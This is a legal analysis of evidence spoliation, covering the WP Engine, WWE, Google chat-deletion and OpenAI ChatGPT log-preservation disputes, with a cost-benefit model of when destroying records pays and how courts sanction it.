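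In the third case, the parties disagreed about whether any relevant evidence had disappeared. WP Engine, which hosts websites, is suing Automattic and its chief executive Matt Mullenweg, a creator of the WordPress software. On 28 July, WP Engine filed *WPE's Motion for Sanctions for Defendants' Spoliation of Evidence* (2026), which accused them of destroying evidence and then concealing the destruction. WP Engine asked the judge to bar Mullenweg from testifying about what deleted messages contained and to instruct jurors to draw an adverse inference about them, according to the Daily Journal's *WP Engine accuses WordPress creator of destroying key evidence* (2026).

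Automattic replied that the only disappearing messages in evidence were Mullenweg's personal conversations with romantic partners. According to Search Engine Journal, Automattic said it had reviewed 1.5 million documents and copied five of his devices, and that WP Engine could not identify any missing message about the case.

*Judge Says He's Leaning Toward Denying WP Engine's Bid to Sanction Automattic* (WPNEWS.io, 11 October 2026) reports a provisional view, not a ruling. The judge considered Mullenweg's post mentioning "Signal with disappearing messages" to be "admittedly problematic", but did not see enough to find that evidence had been destroyed.

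Bayes' rule explains why that gap weakens a motion so much. In the calculation for the supervisor's chat, everyone agreed that the chat had existed and was about the sales manager. If there is only a one in ten chance that Mullenweg sent any relevant message on Signal, even a strong inference about its contents does little to help WP Engine. By contrast, the WWE shareholders had the forensic list of chats, and the FEMA unions had messages from another participant, Kara Voorhies, which showed that Evans and Guy were communicating on Signal.

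### When destroying a record pays

A party gains by destroying a record if disclosing it would cost more, on average, than the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty for destruction. Suppose a company faces a $10 million claim and finds a damaging email. The plaintiff has a 90 per cent chance of winning if the jury sees the email and a 30 per cent chance if it doesn't. The company therefore loses an average of $9 million if the jury sees the email and $3 million if it doesn't, so disclosure costs it $6 million.

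If the company deletes the email, its opponent might discover this and prove it. Call the chance of that p, and call the company's expected loss once it happens X. The company's average loss is then $3 million plus p × (X − $3 million). It gains by deleting the email if:

p × (X − $3 million) < $6 million

Suppose the judge gives an adverse inference instruction that returns the plaintiff's chance of winning to 90 per cent. Then X is $9 million, the same as the company's average loss if it had handed over the email. If the opponent were certain to discover the deletion, the company would be no worse off for deleting the email. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, the company's average loss from deleting it is $4.5 million, half what it would lose by handing it over. Jurors may also find an instruction less persuasive than the email. If the instruction raises the plaintiff's chance only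 to 70 per cent, the company is better off deleting the email even when its opponent is certain to discover the deletion.

| Court's response to proven destruction | Company's expected loss after the response (X) | Chance of detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Inference that partly replaces the email | $7 million | None is high enough |
| Inference that fully replaces the email | $9 million | None is high enough |
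| Default judgment | $10 million | Above 86% |
| Default judgment and a $3 million penalty | $13 million | Above 60% |
| Default judgment and a $20 million penalty | $30 million | Above 22% |

Even a default judgment deters this company only if detection is very likely. The company was already likely to lose with the email in evidence, so losing for certain adds just $1 million to its expected loss. If the chance of detection is 25 per cent, a court would have to impose a loss of more than $27 million on a $10 million claim to deter the company.

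The example leaves out several things that make destruction less attractive. A company that keeps the email might never have to hand it over, because the opponent might not ask for it or the case might settle first. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the jury will see it, the expected cost of keeping it falls to $3 million, and a default judgment deters destruction when the chance of detection is above 43 per cent. Destruction can also lead to prosecution and legal costs, and the judge may stop believing the company's witnesses. An employee who deletes messages may lose a career, even though most of the benefit goes to the company.

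Sometimes, though, an executive may delete messages to protect himself and leave others to pay. That seems closer to the WWE case, in which most of the money came from people who had not changed the timers.

The inference's two purposes, making up for the lost evidence and deterring destruction, conflict most when detection is unlikely. An inference that reflects the evidence accurately gives the opponent, at best, roughly what the record would have given. Deterrence requires more than that, and a judge who uses the inference to provide it asks jurors to believe more than the evidence supports. A separate fine avoids this problem because it can reflect the seriousness of the conduct without changing anyone's view of the facts, as in the $3 million penalty against Plantronics.

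A company that carelessly forgets to issue a hold saves the time and money the hold would have taken, but it hasn't weighed the damage a record could do against the penalty for destroying it. A modest but predictable penalty might be enough to get such companies to issue holds. But curative measures can do no more than repair the harm from a loss, so a careless company whose losses go unnoticed half the time makes up for only half of the harm it causes, on average.

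### Does the threat work?

Motions for spoliation sanctions are rare. Emery Lee's 2011 study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, found them in about 0.15 per cent of civil cases filed in 19 federal districts in 2007 and 2008. The low rate could mean that sanctions deter destruction, but it could also mean that opponents rarely notice missing evidence. Many lawsuits end before anyone examines the records closely. The cases also predate the 2015 rule, which made severe sanctions harder to obtain and so gave opponents less reason to ask for them.

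A motion for sanctions does not prove that anyone destroyed evidence. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused Meta's request for spoliation sanctions against state attorneys general, who were about to take it to trial over social media addiction. The sanctions would have kept a former insider from testifying. Law360's *Meta Loses 'Hail Mary' Sanctions Bid On Eve Of AGs' Trial* quotes the judge calling the request a "Hail Mary attempt to eliminate a strong witness". Counting motions could therefore overstate misconduct in cases where lawyers look for it and leave it out entirely in cases where they don't.

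The rulings against McMahon and Evans show that the threat fails with some well-informed people. WWE's executives had received explicit written instructions, and Evans had managed records policy for a department. But courts never see the executives who read a hold notice and decide not to delete anything, so sanctions rulings would look much the same whether the threat deterred most people or hardly anyone.

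The WWE case gives some idea of how much a strong inference can matter. Laster's opinion is dated 26 May 2026, and trial was due to start on 8 June. Bloomberg Government's *McMahon, WWE Reach Deal With Investors to End UFC Merger Suit* (2026) reported a settlement on 7 June. The shareholders' lawyers called the sanctions a "pivotal victory" in BLB&G's *Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann and Block & Leviton Secure $147.5 Million* (2026). They have an interest in presenting their own motion as decisive, and many cases settle just before trial. Still, the defendants had less than two weeks to prepare to disprove five facts under a demanding standard, which must have made a trial less appealing.

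Laster approved the $147.5 million settlement on 30 November. According to Gibbons (2026), in *$147.5 Million Settlement Approved In WWE Shareholder Lawsuit Over TKO Merger*, the shareholders had sought between $446 million and $949 million, so they recovered between 16 and 33 per cent of what they sought. Nobody can now tell whether the missing messages would have proved their case or were harmless. If the messages would have proved it, the defendants may have saved money by deleting them, despite the sanctions, but if they were harmless, deleting them was an expensive mistake.

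The people who deleted the messages also paid only part of the $147.5 million total. WWE's share was $105 million, of which its insurers covered $72.6 million. McMahon and his insurers agreed to pay the other $42.5 million. BLB&G says that the company and its insurers paid for every defendant except McMahon, which would include Khan, who had encouraged others to use Signal. A penalty on a company deters its executives only if the company passes some of it on to them or watches them more closely.

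Courts can make up for a low chance of detection with larger penalties, but only up to a point. Making detection more likely also strengthens deterrence, since doubling the chance halves the penalty needed. In the WWE case, the data on McMahon's devices contributed much to detection by preserving the history of the timers after the messages had gone. An organisation could keep such a history deliberately by recording every change to its deletion settings in a log that the people making the changes cannot edit.

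## Google's auto-deleted chats before three courts

Google's system deleted most internal chats by default, unlike in the WWE case, where a forensic record of changes to Signal's timers showed who had chosen to make messages disappear. Three federal judges considered Google's practice between 2023 and 2025, each in a suit accusing the company of unlawfully protecting a monopoly. James Donato, in San Francisco, found that Google had intended to deprive its opponents of evidence, and he let a jury draw an adverse inference. Amit Mehta, in Washington, and Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, criticised Google but imposed no sanction.

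### A setting called history

Google's staff message each other on the company's own software, which was called Google Talk, then Hangouts, and now Google Chat. Each conversation has a setting called history. The Justice Department's *Memorandum in Support of the United States' Motion for Sanctions Against Google* (2023) describes how the setting worked until February 2023. Google generally kept messages for between 30 days and 18 months if history was on, and deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. History was off by default in many chats, including all those between two people. An employee could turn it on, but that saved only the messages sent afterward.

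Google made chats off the record by default in September 2008. In a memo announcing the change, Kent Walker, then Google's general counsel, said it was meant to "avoid inadvertent retention of instant messages". He also asked staff to "think twice" before writing about "hot topics". Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Ad Tech)* quotes the memo. Edelman, an economist and long-standing critic of Google, has collected the filings about its chats on his website.

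In his findings of March 2023, Donato described how this default worked under a litigation hold. The hold in his case covered about 360 Google employees, about 40 of them custodians. Google preserved their emails automatically. For chats, it told them to turn history on if they discussed anything relevant to the case, and left the decision to each of them. Google could have turned history on for everyone under the hold but did not, and nobody checked whether employees were doing it themselves.

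This was a lot to expect of employees. Suppose two managers start chatting about a meeting and move on to the fees Google charges app developers. They have to notice the change of subject, remember the lawsuit and turn history on before they write anything important. If they notice five minutes late, they can save the messages from those five minutes only by copying them elsewhere within a day.

Google also ran a training programme called Communicate with Care, which its opponents cited in all three cases. In one exercise, an engineer working until 11 p.m. on a product that keeps crashing drafts an email entitled "This Thing Will Never Work". One answer option is to chat "off the record" instead. The feedback describes this as "Better than sending the email, but not without risk", because Google does not retain such chats but a colleague might copy the text. Google's opponents tended to quote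 only the first half of that sentence. Discouraging an angry late-night email is ordinary advice, but the only advantage the exercise gives for chatting instead is that Google will not keep the chat.

### What Google told Judge Donato

Donato's case began as a dispute over the 30 per cent fee that Google charged Epic Games, which makes the video game Fortnite, on what players spent in the game's Android app. Epic secretly added its own payment system to the app. Google removed Fortnite from its Play Store on 13 August 2020, and Epic sued the same day. Donato handled Epic's suit together with similar ones from consumers, other developers and state attorneys general.

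In October 2020 Google assured the court that it had taken appropriate steps to preserve relevant evidence, but did not mention that it was still deleting chats every day. It told the court about the deletions only in October 2021, many months after the plaintiffs had begun asking about chats.

The plaintiffs asked for sanctions in October 2022, and Donato heard witnesses in January 2023. Genaro Lopez, who led Google's information governance, confirmed that the company could have turned history on for everyone under the hold. Two executives, Jamie Rosenberg and Jim Kolotouros, testified in the case that they had kept history off throughout their time at Google. Donato then ordered Google to give more information about its practice in other lawsuits. Google admitted that, in cases going back five years, it had never turned history on to preserve all the relevant people's chats.

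Google had instructed employees to save relevant chats, and it argued that it had met its duty by taking reasonable steps under a rule that "does not call for perfection", according to Edelman, in *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*. Google also denied that the plaintiffs had been prejudiced. They had its contracts, emails, presentations, strategy documents and transaction data, and in its view they had not explained why chats would contain anything different. Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, reports that Google told the press that the deleted messages were not substantive.

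Part of this defence is reasonable. Most workplace chat has nothing to do with any lawsuit, and a company under a litigation hold does not have to start recording its phone calls, which off-the-record chats resemble. But unlike a call, a chat is a record as soon as someone types it, and Google's own documents cast doubt on the claim that the deleted chats were trivial. In July 2019 its staff wrote that users often turned history off "to discuss sensitive topics". Some of those topics were no doubt salaries or illnesses, but an employee worried about an antitrust suit would probably also consider market share sensitive.

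In March 2023 Donato held that Google had not taken reasonable steps to preserve the chats, that their loss had prejudiced the plaintiffs, and that Google had intended to deprive them of the chats. He objected that each employee had "carte blanche" to decide what was relevant in a complex antitrust case. On intent, he pointed out that employees were aware of the risk of litigation and valued being able to go off the record. Google could have kept every chat once the suit began, but it decided against this without assessing the cost.

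Donato read intent more broadly than the courts did in the earlier cases about automatic deletion. The defendants in *FTC v. Noland* and *WeRide* had taken new steps to get rid of records after learning of an investigation or a suit. Google's default was almost twelve years old when Epic sued, so the company cannot have adopted it to keep evidence from Epic. Donato's finding therefore depends on what Google did after the suit began. The company knew about the daily deletion and could easily have stopped it, but it told the court that its preservation was in order. On that reasoning, leaving a routine schedule running can amount to intent to deprive, but only if strong evidence shows that the company understood what it was losing.

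Donato ordered Google to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees for bringing the sanctions motion. He postponed any other sanction until he could see what evidence the plaintiffs had obtained elsewhere, and he made clear that the lost chats would not decide the whole case.

In February 2023, he had already ordered Google to search its surviving chats, including some deleted ones still temporarily in backup files, for phrases such as "history off". The Justice Department, which was suing Google in another court, received nearly 20,000 of the resulting chats and described some in *The United States' Reply in Support of Its Motion for Sanctions* (2023). A senior Android strategist had written that she discussed revenue-sharing agreements "all day" with history off, while under several litigation holds. Another employee explained that his group kept history off "so that we can speak (more) freely".

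Such remarks survive mainly because chat history was on when people made them. They are good evidence that employees moved conversations to avoid leaving a record, but weak evidence of how often they did so, because groups that always kept history off left few traces.

### The instruction and the verdict

In a pretrial order, *Epic Games Inc v Google LLC* (2023), Donato chose a permissive inference, which he called "a reasonable and proportionate remedy". He also refused Google's last-minute request to try the case without a jury. The other plaintiffs' cases went into settlement proceedings, so only Epic's reached trial, in November and December 2023.

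The jurors also heard about misuse of attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential requests for legal advice. In his *Order re Google's Renewed Motion for Judgment as Matter of Law*, from July 2024, Donato wrote that employees, including chief executive Sundar Pichai, had improperly claimed the privilege to keep communications secret. Pichai had admitted marking emails as privileged just to indicate that they were confidential. Donato also described a "widespread understanding within the company" that people should discuss sensitive topics in ways that evaded preservation. *Judge Slams Google's 'Deeply Troubling' Tactics As Trial Ends* (Albarazi, 2023) reported that he called Google's conduct a "frontal assault on the administration of justice" as the evidence ended on 1 December.

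Donato's 55-page *Final Jury Instructions for Epic Trial* (2023) covered the inference in two sentences. He told jurors that they had seen evidence that chats "were deleted with the intent to prevent their use in litigation", and that they could infer that the deleted messages "contained evidence that would have been unfavorable to Google in this case".

The wording is mild for a judge who had already found intent. He told jurors only that they had "seen evidence" of intent, not that he had found it. When a judge leaves intent to the jury, the Rule 37(e) committee's note requires jurors to find it before drawing the inference, but he did not ask them to do so. The instruction also did not connect the missing messages to any particular issue, so jurors had to decide whether a lost chat was more likely to concern Google's deals with phone makers, its billing rules or its rivals. In the WWE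 case, by contrast, Laster presumed five specific facts against the defendants.

The jury found unanimously for Epic on 11 December 2023. It decided that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in distributing Android apps and in billing for in-app digital purchases. It also found that Google's agreements with developers and phone makers had unreasonably restrained trade.

One juror later told the news service MLex that the deleted chats had affected the decision, according to The Verge's *Epic v. Google* (2023). The juror also found Epic's chief executive "very honest" and more credible than Google's. This is rare direct evidence that lost records influenced a verdict, but it comes from only one of nine jurors. It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from Donato's instruction and how much from the testimony about the chats, which may have made jurors distrust Google's witnesses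 even without the instruction.

Epic had plenty of evidence besides the deleted chats. Much of the trial concerned whether Google's app store competed in the same market as Apple's. Epic's economist testified that it did not, and Epic produced a document in which Google staff had asked how to keep Play the "preeminent distribution platform for Android". Donato relied on such evidence when he refused to overturn the verdict. But he had to decide only whether the jury had enough evidence to find for Epic, not whether it would have done so without hearing about the deleted chats.

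The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict and Donato's injunction against Google in July 2025. Google's appeal focused on how to define the market, its right to a trial without a jury, and the scope of the injunction, so the decision left Donato's finding on the chats in place but did little to settle whether other judges should infer intent as he did.

### The search case

The Justice Department sued Google in Washington on 20 October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. The department argued that Google should have stopped deleting chats in May 2019, when it began withholding documents on the grounds that it had compiled them in connection with the department's investigation. Linn had reasoned similarly about Rambus: a company that foresees litigation clearly enough to withhold documents on those grounds also has to preserve evidence. The department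 argued that the duty began at the latest on 30 August 2019, when it sent Google a formal demand for information.

Whether the duty began in May or August hardly mattered, because Google kept deleting chats until February 2023, more than three years after either date.

The department's best evidence was Google's written reply to a questionnaire about its electronic records. The questionnaire, sent in October 2019, asked for answers based on employees' actual practices as well as company policy. Google replied in November that it had put a hold in place and that "the legal hold suspends auto-deletion". It made no exception for chats with history off. An attached policy from 2015 did mention keeping chats that were "on the record", so a suspicious reader might have guessed that Google treated other chats differently.

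Google wrote its first separate policy on chat retention in November 2020, a few weeks after the Justice Department sued. The policy confirmed that "everyone has history off by default". By March 2022 the department had noticed that Google seemed to have produced only a few hundred chats, although employees regularly used chat for relevant business. Google replied that it had followed the agreed procedures. The department did not receive a copy of the policy until January 2023.

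Google mainly answered the sanctions motion by arguing that the department had waited too long to complain about a practice it could have discovered years earlier. Google pointed to letters it had sent to investigators in Texas before the suit, a joint statement filed in the Play Store case in December 2021, and public help pages for Google Chat. In a separate investigation, the department's lawyers had noted that Google did not collect chats unless they were "on the record". Google also argued that the policy was reasonable because it had determined that chats with history off were "less likely to be substantive".

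The department replied that Google had told different people about parts of the practice but had never explained the whole of it. None of the communications Google cited disclosed that chat history was off by default, that Google deleted history-off chats every 24 hours, or that turning history on did not save earlier messages. The department also argued that Rule 37(e) sets no deadline for requesting sanctions.

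Google had to preserve the evidence, and its opponent was entitled to believe a direct written answer about auto-deletion. Google has a fair point about the separate investigation, since a lawyer who knew that the company collected only on-the-record chats could have asked what became of the rest. That shows at most that the department was slow to complain.

Mehta was more cautious than Donato. In an interim order, he wrote that he could not yet find intent to deprive, or even determine whether Google had failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the chats. He asked to read Google's hold notices and reminders privately. He also ordered 20 custodians chosen by the department to submit sworn declarations about how they had preserved chats and what they discussed with history off, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)*. Donato had examined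 the same deletion system, so the difference suggests that a finding of intent can depend heavily on what a judge has heard from witnesses.

On 5 August 2024, after a trial without a jury, Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that accompany it. He noted that Google had continued to delete chats after issuing a hold for the investigation. He was also "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid "creating a paper trail for regulators and litigants", and wrote that it had "trained its employees, rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". He thought this helped explain why the case lacked the openly anticompetitive messages that surfaced in earlier monopoly cases, such as the government's suit against Microsoft.

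Training people not to write things down is generally lawful, unlike destroying records that are under a litigation hold. Google's chats blurred this distinction because employees could write as freely as in an email, and two days later the company would have no record of what they wrote. Mehta criticized both practices, but Rule 37(e) applies only to the deletion.

Mehta nevertheless declined to sanction Google because the sanctions the plaintiffs had requested "do not move the needle" on its liability. He made no finding on intent. According to Edelman, he considered one unnecessary because the antitrust claims did not require it. That explains why he did not need to decide whether Google meant to harm competition, but it leaves open whether Google meant to keep chats from its opponents, which is the question under Rule 37(e)(2). Mehta warned that any company that relies on employees to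 identify and preserve evidence "does so at its own peril", and that Google, which had avoided sanctions in this case, "may not be so lucky in the next one".

### The advertising technology case

The next ruling came from Brinkema. The Justice Department and a group of states had sued Google in Virginia on 24 January 2023 over the software that websites use to sell advertising space. About two weeks later, Google agreed to stop deleting the chats of employees under a hold. Almost all the losses therefore happened before the suit, whereas in the Play Store case chats had kept disappearing for about two and a half years after Epic sued. To win sanctions, the government had to show that Google should have foreseen this suit well before 2023. It argued that Google had placed many employees under a hold months or years too late.

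The government supported its motion with nine single-spaced pages of examples. Several come from senior people in Google's advertising business, one of whom wrote "ugh pl stop this chat, for some reason History is on". In January 2020, a month after coming under a hold, a product manager proposed a chat "with history off and without Nitish". According to the government, she wanted to exclude her colleague Nitish Korula because he was also under a hold.

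Another exhibit provides a rare estimate of how many chats were lost. For two trial witnesses, the number of substantive chats Google could produce increased eightfold after it stopped the automatic deletion. If they chatted as much as before, about seven-eighths of their earlier chats were gone. That estimate could be too high, because the government chose these two witnesses, presumably for the striking change, and they may have chatted more for other reasons. It could also be too low, because employees who know Google is saving their chats have a reason to write less.

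Google answered that the motion came too late and that the government had not proved any relevant chats were missing. It also argued that the government had to show intent to deprive by clear and convincing evidence, the higher standard that the Second Circuit rejected the following year in *Hoffer*. The government wanted Brinkema to presume that the lost chats were unfavourable. As alternatives, it suggested limiting what some of Google's witnesses could say or publicly reprimanding the company.

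At a hearing on 27 August 2024, shortly before the trial, Brinkema called Walker's 2008 memo an "incredible smoking gun". She also said that if Google had kept history on, an employee who wanted a chat to disappear would have had to delete it, and the government could have asked why. With history off by default, the government could not ask that, she said, because "everything is deleted unless it's saved".

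As with the supervisor's chat, automatic deletion makes it harder to infer what the missing messages contained. The inference is stronger if employees deliberately moved sensitive conversations to history-off chats, as many of the government's examples suggest they did. But nobody can tell which of the missing chats contained those conversations.

Brinkema ruled on 17 April 2025 that Google had unlawfully monopolised the markets for the software that websites use to manage their advertising space and for the exchanges that auction it. She wrote that Google's disregard of the rules on spoliation and its misuse of attorney-client privilege "may well be sanctionable". But the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable, so she saw no need at that stage to draw an adverse inference or impose another sanction.

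### Whether a judge who finds liability needs an inference

| | Play Store (Donato) | Search (Mehta) | Advertising technology (Brinkema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the duty | By August 2020, when Epic sued | May or August 2019, according to the government | Well before the January 2023 suit, according to the government |
| Who decided liability | Jury | Judge | Judge |
| Finding of intent to deprive | Yes | None | None |
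| Sanction | Legal fees and a permissive inference | None | None |
| Effect on the result | One juror said the chats mattered | None, by Mehta's account | None, because other evidence proved liability |

Part of the difference comes from who decided liability. Donato had to instruct the jurors before they reached a verdict, so he could not wait to see whether Epic needed the inference. Mehta and Brinkema decided liability themselves and could weigh the surviving evidence first. Google tried to avoid a jury in the Play Store case and failed. It succeeded in the advertising case by paying the damages the government claimed, which removed the main ground for a jury trial. Google may have preferred a judge for many reasons, including the technical subject, but it also meant that no jury in that case heard about its chats.

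As a matter of proof, Mehta and Brinkema were right that they did not need an adverse inference. Emails and testimony had already persuaded them, so presuming that some lost chats were also unfavourable would have added nothing and would have given Google another issue to raise on appeal.

The reasoning is less satisfying for the claims the government lost. Mehta found no monopoly over search advertising as a whole, and Brinkema rejected a claim about a third market, for the networks that advertisers use to buy space. Candid chats about which companies Google's staff regarded as competitors might have helped the government with either claim. They might not have changed the result, since judges define markets largely from economic evidence, and a vague presumption about missing messages is a poor substitute for it. But each claim raised its own question of liability, and a judge could reasonably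 ask whether the lost chats might have supported the ones that failed.

Waiting until the end also weakens deterrence, because a company that deletes its chats faces no added penalty if the remaining evidence proves the case against it. Donato's fee award avoided this problem by making Google pay for the sanctions dispute whatever the jury later decided about the Play Store. Mehta and Brinkema could have considered a similar award without presuming anything about the contents of the chats. They would first have had to make the findings they left open, on reasonable steps and on prejudice or intent, which would have added work to already enormous cases. A fee award would have been a small cost to Google beside the antitrust rulings, and would mainly have warned other companies that a court will make them pay for such deletions even when the deletions change nothing else in the case.

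Leaving intent undecided can also create work for later courts. If an appeals court overturned the liability ruling in either case, the government might need the inference, and a judge would have to decide years later what Google had intended. In May 2025, advertisers and other companies suing Google in New York over its advertising technology asked for permission to seek an adverse inference as well. They cited all three judges' criticisms of Google, according to Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation*. MLex's *Google opposes adverse inference in US advertisers' monopolization suit* (2025) reports that Google replied that the claims came too late and that nobody could show that relevant evidence was lost.

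On 27 October 2025 Kevin Castel, the judge in New York, issued a partial ruling against Google based on Brinkema's decision, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). He applied issue preclusion, which prevents a party from rearguing an issue that another court has already decided against it. For the points that Castel adopted, the plaintiffs no longer need an inference from the missing chats.

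Google's opponents in new cases cannot rely on a finding of intent from Brinkema, because she did not make one. Even if she had, issue preclusion might not have applied to it. The doctrine generally covers only issues that the first court had to resolve to reach its decision, as Donato explained when he rejected Google's attempt to rely on Epic's earlier case against Apple, and Brinkema did not need a finding about chats for her judgment. Opponents may therefore have to prove Google's intent from the beginning, though they can use the same documents. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* reports that a group of states led by Texas filed its own motion for spoliation sanctions in a separate advertising suit in January 2025.

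### Google's practice since 2023

Google changed its practice because of pressure from its opponents, before any of the three judges had ruled on its chats. On 7 February 2023, with the Justice Department about to file its motion in the search case, Google agreed to stop the automatic deletion and set history "permanently" on for employees under a hold. The change took effect within about two days. Donato issued his findings the following month.

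Google took a few days to make a change that would have prevented most of the dispute if made in 2019 or 2020. That speed undermines any claim that keeping the chats had been technically difficult. It does not prove that keeping them was cheap, since someone still has to search and review the saved messages. But Google never assessed that cost before deciding to let the deletions continue.

The New York Times reported in November 2024 that Google had since made saving chats its general default, and that employees under a hold could no longer turn history off. In one chat, some employees responded to the news by setting up a WhatsApp group. A rule that covers Google Chat will not save messages on an employee's personal WhatsApp account. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to settle a shareholder suit over its antitrust problems by spending $500 million over ten years on legal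 compliance. The terms also covered preserving communications.

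## Preserving records at an AI developer

Google deleted chats among its own staff, but most of the disputed records in the copyright litigation against OpenAI are conversations between ChatGPT and members of the public, who are not parties to it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train AI models and that ChatGPT repeated some of that text to users. Other news publishers filed similar suits, and a federal court in New York is handling them together with book authors' cases. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

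The publishers offered examples of ChatGPT repeating their articles. OpenAI (2025) replied in a brief of 23 May that the publishers had obtained these examples by manipulating the system, once by threatening "thermonuclear war" unless it complied. That reply made the output logs, OpenAI's stored records of what users asked and what ChatGPT answered, more important to the case. They are the most direct evidence of whether ordinary users also received copied articles.

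### How long each record lasts

New ChatGPT conversations go into tables that OpenAI can search. After about 30 days, OpenAI deletes the conversations users chose not to keep and compresses the rest for long-term storage, according to the publishers suing it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). In May 2025, OpenAI put the number of records it had kept at more than 60 billion. It said that to search them all, it would first have to decompress them and then build a search tool.

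Compressing logs preserves their text, but it can keep an opponent from using them before trial, much as deletion would. Someone has to pay to unpack, store and search the data, and the company that compressed it estimates the cost. The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued. That would be roughly once a month, which suggests a routine process that nobody suspended.

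Compressed logs are probably not "lost" under Rule 37(e), because a company can restore them. OpenAI later retrieved millions of them for a sample. A judge could reasonably make the developer pay for decompressing the logs, but an adverse inference would be hard to justify while the text still exists.

Users can also delete a conversation or start a "temporary" one that OpenAI does not keep in long-term storage. OpenAI says it cannot recover these conversations after erasing them, and that users, not the company, decide which ones to delete. Users do make that choice, but OpenAI runs the software that erases the conversations and could copy them first.

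Businesses use a programming interface, or API, to send questions from their own software to the same models and receive answers. The publishers say OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs. They also say that shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched those logs for the examples attached to the complaint. OpenAI said the logs for the version of ChatGPT sold to large organisations were outside its possession, custody or control.

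Training datasets last longer. OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers and experts inspect them on its own laptops, in a room in San Francisco. It says the only training datasets it has ever deleted are two collections of books.

### From a letter to an order

OpenAI's duty to preserve evidence for the Times's suit began by December 2023 at the latest, so the parties have argued mainly about which records it covers. On 23 January 2024 the Times wrote to OpenAI that the duty included "output generated by the Models", especially output that repeated training material. OpenAI answered in February that it would keep following its privacy policies, and that retaining every conversation indefinitely would be disproportionate and "not feasible". OpenAI says the Times never replied and first objected ten months later. But the publishers' motion cites an email from the Times dated 5 March 2024, without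 describing it.

Google had told the Justice Department in writing that its litigation hold suspended auto-deletion. OpenAI told its opponent that deletion would continue. A company trying to hide evidence would be less likely to disclose this, so the disclosure is useful evidence about OpenAI's intent, but it does not reduce its duty to preserve records. If OpenAI could reasonably have kept more of the relevant logs, its letter shows that it considered the question and decided not to.

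In January 2025 the publishers asked for an order to preserve the logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts in *Order* that she first refused "wholesale preservation" but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. She also asked for a legal reason "why you can't, as opposed to why you would not". OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May it still had not said whether it would set the chats aside without an order, and the publishers had given the judge figures suggesting that it was deleting a significant number.

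On 13 May 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to keep, and store separately, every output log it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order came 503 days after the Times sued. Because OpenAI held deleted chats for about 30 days, the order could save almost nothing that users had deleted in the first fifteen months of the case.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider, arguing that the deleted chats would add nothing to the billions it had kept. Wang (2025) refused in a second *Order*, three days after the first. She repeated a hypothetical from the January hearing, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the conversations. The surviving chats would then contain fewer copied articles than the full set.

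OpenAI called this speculation, pointing out that the publishers had not identified any outside user who had obtained their articles this way, let alone one who had then deleted the evidence. But the publishers could hardly have found such a user without access to the logs. Wang kept the order in force while leaving relevance and proportionality open for further argument. That was sensible given the uncertainty, because she could lift the order later, whereas deleted chats would be lost permanently.

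### Users' privacy

OpenAI argued that people use ChatGPT to draft wedding vows, plan household budgets and develop business ideas, and that those who delete a conversation have the strongest claim to privacy. One user, Spark Innovations, asked to join the case to protect its trade secrets. OpenAI also said that full compliance, covering every user and product, would take months of engineering work to rebuild parts of its data systems, and would make it harder to obey privacy laws that give users the right to have their data deleted.

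The publishers thought the technical objection was overstated, because OpenAI already kept "tens of billions" of conversations in the ordinary course of business, MediaPost reported. Their point is persuasive about storage, since OpenAI had begun placing some of the chats in a separate legal-hold database within days of the order. Extending this to every product may well have been much harder, because each can have its own storage and customer contracts.

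The privacy objection is stronger. Wang's order only required OpenAI to keep the chats, not to show them to the publishers, so the immediate intrusion was limited. But a chat OpenAI still holds can leak, or a court in another case can demand it. The order also covered exactly the conversations people had tried to get rid of, and very few of those people could have known they needed to object.

OpenAI proposed a narrower plan. The publishers would identify users who had generated relevant outputs, and OpenAI would preserve those users' future chats. It would also draw two anonymous samples, one from the chats it normally kept and one that included chats it would normally have deleted, so that experts could check whether the samples differed. In return, it wanted the parties to ask Wang to lift the order. The publishers refused.

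The two samples would have addressed Wang's question directly and might have required keeping deleted chats for only a short time. The proposal to identify accounts was less useful because the publishers could not see who was using ChatGPT to copy their articles. Wang later ordered similar sampling, and OpenAI searched an extended set of its 30-day tables to carry it out. The public version of the publishers' motion redacts the result.

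On 3 June OpenAI (2025) took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein. The parties eventually settled the dispute by agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), entered on 9 October, ended the duty to save newly deleted chats as of 26 September. OpenAI had to keep what it had already set aside, except data from user requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had listed, many of them apparently news sites.

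This settlement resembles OpenAI's offer in May to preserve particular accounts. The publishers had gained four and a half months of deleted chats from most of the world, and they kept their right to argue that OpenAI had breached its general duty under Rule 37(e). Their willingness to give up the broad order suggests that a preservation order covering everyone may be most useful temporarily, while the parties work out which records they need.

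### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also asked to examine 120 million of the surviving chats, from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which the publishers accepted as a first step. OpenAI then removed identifying details from the chats but resisted handing over the whole sample. In November 2025 Wang ordered it to hand over all 20 million.

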